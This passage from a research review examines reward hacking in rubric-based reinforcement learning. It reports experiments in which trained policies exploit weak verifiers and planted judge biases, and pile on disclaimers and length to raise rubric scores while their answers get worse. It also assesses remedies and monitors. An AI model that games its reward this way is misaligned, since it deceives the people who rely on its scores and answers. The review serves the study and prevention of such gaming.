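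Crome's edit labels need the same check, and Srivastava and colleagues don't seem to have published one. People could compare 80 edited pairs for each of five common traits, without knowing which version was the edit. The pairs should come from the data left after filtering, where wrong labels are likely to be most concentrated. If people rejected far more conciseness labels than accuracy labels, the oracle's definition of conciseness would probably be at fault, and improving it would fix more labels than correcting them one by one.

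## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the criteria?

When a policy trains on a verifier's labels, the verifier's mistakes do more damage than they would in a one-off test. A criterion that the verifier wrongly passes earns as much reward as one the answer meets, so training reinforces whatever produced the wrong pass. In several experiments from 2026, the rubric score kept rising while the answers stopped improving or got worse. A better verifier solves part of this problem. The rest comes from the rubric and how its points combine, and the remedies so far only reduce it.

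### From three criteria to a reward

The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Suppose the rubric for a question about a medicine has three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the policy writes three answers:

| Answer | States the maximum dose (5) | Warns about alcohol (3) | Makes no false claim (2) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | yes | no | yes | 0.7 |
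| Longer, with one false claim | yes | yes | no | 0.8 |
| True but vague | no | no | yes | 0.2 |

The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the average for the same question, which is 0.57 here. It makes the first two answers more likely and the third less likely, and it reinforces the answer with the false claim most strongly. This happens even though the verifier made no mistake, because the weights add more for an alcohol warning than they subtract for an error.

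Some released models have been trained on rewards of this kind. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a model that searches for sources and cites them in long answers. Its developers trained it on rubrics that changed during training, with a judge scoring each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) also cite work by DeepSeek and the Kimi team as examples of rubric-based rewards, but this evidence is second-hand and doesn't show whether people or models wrote the criteria.

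### A weak verifier and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published a test in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large dataset of rubrics written by language models. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

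Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. The verifier and a panel of three leading models then checked the answers against the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier passed now but had failed 25 steps earlier, and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject}}{\text{weight of all newly passed criteria}}$$

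With the weak verifier, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the policy was mostly learning to earn credit that no panel member would have given. With the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem when trained with the weak verifier. Their rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

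Such a rise did not occur with the strong verifier. This counts against the explanation that part of it could come from a policy running out of real improvements to make, which would leave noise as a growing share of the new passes.

The damage looks smaller on HealthBench, an outside test with its own rubric. The medical policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of the gain, but their figures give about a fifth.) The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% and stayed close to that score. So even training with the badly exploited verifier improved the policy overall, at least by HealthBench's rubric.

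The wrong passes were of the three kinds described in the previous section, such as credit for an answer that met only part of a criterion. The proportion of each kind barely changed during training, so the policy produced more mistakes of the same kinds.

Asking a panel of three leading models to check every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the weak verifier's scores didn't reveal a problem. The measure can't detect a bad rubric, though, because it treats answers written to the rubric as the target.

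In the same experiment, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine by the panel's standard when the rubric was in its prompt. Without the rubric in its prompt, the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38. The model could already satisfy most of the criteria, but it lacked information about what the rubric would require.

### Which of a verifier's biases does a policy exploit first?

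In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases the verifier has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known one in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's normal score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing for the user, a special format or praise for itself. They recorded the bonus and the normal score separately, so they could see when the policy began to trade normal score for the bonus.

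Qwen3-4B exploited the planted bias in six of eight runs. Wang and colleagues compared the starting point with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer did.

| Planted bias | Training data | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
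| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct (instruction following) | 1.09 | 116 |
| Special format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, exploitation began earlier when the feature was more common in good answers. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that when good answers often have a feature, ordinary training makes it more frequent, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. This would be a problem for oracles, whose likely biases include ones toward caveats and tidy structure, which good answers often have anyway.

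The biases discovered late did the most harm. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs to find when exploitation starts, without access to the separate scores. The best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained real exploitation, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A bonus of 0.5 for a single feature is also much cruder than the mixture of slight biases in a real judge.

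### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Even if the verifier applied every criterion correctly, the policy could still get worse in ways that no criterion covers. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the original model and from the medical policy trained with the strong verifier. The panel judged the answers with the rubric and, separately, without it.

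With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. These are the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
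| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Although the reversal is striking, the judges without the rubric had instructions that put the trained policy at a disadvantage, because its answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The instructions named the five qualities in the table, and two of those, conciseness and relevance, count against a long answer almost by definition. They also told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer.

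The drop in factual correctness also needs careful interpretation, because the scale counts false claims regardless of how many claims an answer makes. An answer with one or two errors scores 5, and one with five or more scores 1. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers meeting more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims but also more claims overall, with almost no change in the share that were false. The policy may therefore be making more claims without being less accurate per claim, though a patient who reads more false statements is still worse off.

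Other evidence suggests that the reversal is real in medicine, though less so elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar experiment with Qwen3-4B and another verifier. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 94%. For creative and practical writing, both judges nearly always preferred the trained model's answers. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. Because these two capable judges disagree so widely, neither result is strong evidence of which answers a scientist would prefer, and none of these experiments asked scientists to compare the answers.

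### Ninety percent of the weight rewards including something

Mahmoud and colleagues think the problem comes from what rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics into those that reward an answer for containing something and those that reward it for avoiding something. Inclusion criteria had 90.2% of the weight, and avoidance criteria had 8.6%. Criteria that required the judge to check whether the answer was true had only 3.6% of the weight.

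A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full a RubricHub rubric for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. "Mostly between one and four" would nearly answer the question. The rubric has 16 criteria, including a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and at least two uses each of two technical names for the injury. It also rewards brevity, but a policy trained on it can earn far more by adding sections.

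The trained policy's scores follow the criteria's weights. It met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The score on criteria that required a specific fact rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, so the policy can add it without the knowledge needed to supply a specific fact.

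Replacing the oracle with physicians would reduce this tilt but not remove it. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, inclusion criteria have 76.1% of the weight and avoidance criteria have 22.5%. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. But that test used the same policy, trained on RubricHub, so it doesn't show what training on the physicians' rubrics would do.

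All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't train a policy on rubrics with more avoidance criteria to see whether its answers improved, and they ran each configuration only once.

### Does adding up the points cause the problem?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, attributes the problem mostly to adding up points across criteria, which lets an answer that misses the one decision that matters earn back the lost points with easy extras. To measure the incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9.

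They then trained policies with different ways of combining the criteria and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score each policy on two parts of HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| How the reward combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
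|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing for each group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In the second row, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by half, so reporting only coverage would hide the decline. This policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shortening the answers barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

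Grouping the criteria did help. In the medicine example, suppose stating the dose and making no false claim form one group, and an answer earns the group's 7 points only if it does both. The short, accurate answer still earns 0.7, but the longer one with the false claim drops from 0.8 to 0.3, so training on the same three criteria now favours the better answer.

But showing the grader the whole list and asking for one overall rating did about as well as the paper's own method (the last row), and it needs no new rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single rating worked better than a sum. Every trained policy in the table still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness, whereas training the model to imitate good answers from RubricHub, without any reward, raised the score to 66.3. Replacing the sum is therefore only a partial remedy. The two explanations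 are compatible, because a list made up mostly of things to include offers easy points and a sum lets the policy collect them.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Shan and Shao's survey describes exploiting a rubric as overfitting to a single estimate of what matters. Rubric Dropout, published by Yang and colleagues in August 2026, adapts a standard remedy for overfitting by leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and testing uses the full rubric.

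Suppose two answers each lead a rival by three points. One answer's lead comes from a single criterion worth three points, and the other's comes from three criteria worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the average lead is 1.5 points in both cases. But the first answer loses its whole lead on half of the steps, and the second on only one step in eight. Dropout makes the reward for a single trick less dependable than the reward for a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have proved that it explains their results.

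They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the verifier, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to questions from other datasets. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. These are Claude's average scores late in training, over steps 400 to 600:

| Model size | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
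|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropout requires no extra resources and substantially improves the largest model's science score, but it only slows the decline. That score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

The medical gains may be noise. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, but Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. One run scored 26.2, but the other scored 23.1, which is no better than training without dropout.

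Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria ask for nearly the same thing, 50% dropout removes both on only a quarter of the steps, and on the rest at least one still rewards the shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping them together. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. However, the largest gain was measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs, and it would disappear against the stronger one.

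Because criteria are dropped at random, a warning about a dangerous drug interaction also earns no reward on up to half of the training steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that should never be dropped, but they haven't tested this.

### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

Dropout leaves the criteria unchanged. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them before training, but nobody can foresee every shortcut the policy might find, so other methods revise the rubric while the policy trains. An earlier approach, online elicitation, compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory. A language model examines the policy's answers for signs of reward hacking and for flaws in the rubric, and stores its notes. Before each revision, another model reads the recent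 notes and searches for older ones about similar problems. It can then add, delete, split, merge or reweight criteria.

With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, AMARIS scored 35.6 on HealthBench using one shared rubric, compared with 33.0 for the best fixed-rubric method. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with definite answers, it scored 41.1, compared with 38.8. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reassuring because a policy can't raise its score there by satisfying a judge.

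A further experiment suggests that the gain comes mostly from having a better rubric at the end, and much less from changing it along the way:

| Rubric used in training | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| The initial one, fixed | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| Revised during training, without memory | 33.9 | 39.1 |
| The final one from an AMARIS run, fixed from the start | 35.5 | 40.9 |
| Revised during training, with memory | 35.5 | 41.2 |

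A developer could therefore train once, study what went wrong, fix the rubric and train again. People could also review the rubric between the two runs, which they can't easily do while it changes at every step. Revising the rubric without memory gained almost nothing, so how a system revises it seems to matter more than how often.

AMARIS processes about 2.7 million tokens of analysis per training step. Running that analysis in the background kept the extra training time to about 5%, but didn't reduce the computation required. Wu and colleagues don't report whether judges without a rubric preferred the resulting answers, which is the test that exposed the problem.

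### Writing down what to avoid

If rubrics reward including too much, the obvious fix is to add penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives each group of criteria a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. Removing these conditions lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. Penalties written in advance have the weakness that Mahmoud and colleagues identified, because nobody can list every way a response can go wrong.

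Baldo and colleagues instead write penalties for what has already gone wrong. Their method, Dynalize, applies to a trained reward model, the kind that Crome produces, and not to a rubric. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's answers with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, and a smaller model checks every answer against the current list. The reward becomes

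$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - 0.5\,n(x, y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of penalties that the answer triggers. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers trigger it any more.

The habits that developed without penalties would have been hard to predict. In a policy trained to reply as a counsellor, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. A policy trained to write short stories came to use the word "galactic" in nearly all of them, whatever the prompt. These habits are harmless in a single answer and become a problem only across many, so there would be little reason to forbid them in a criterion that judges answers one at a time.

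With penalties, the counselling policy averaged 3.84 on an outside test late in training, compared with 3.39 without them. The story-writing policy averaged 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without. Both policies also reached higher peak scores with penalties. The reward model's scores were lower with penalties, as expected if part of the higher scores without penalties had come from exploiting the reward model.

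Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found, which is similar to what Crome does with edited answers. The policy still learned to exploit the new reward model, and penalties still helped. Crome's published policy test lasted only three rounds, so it can't show whether its reward models would resist exploitation better over hundreds of steps.
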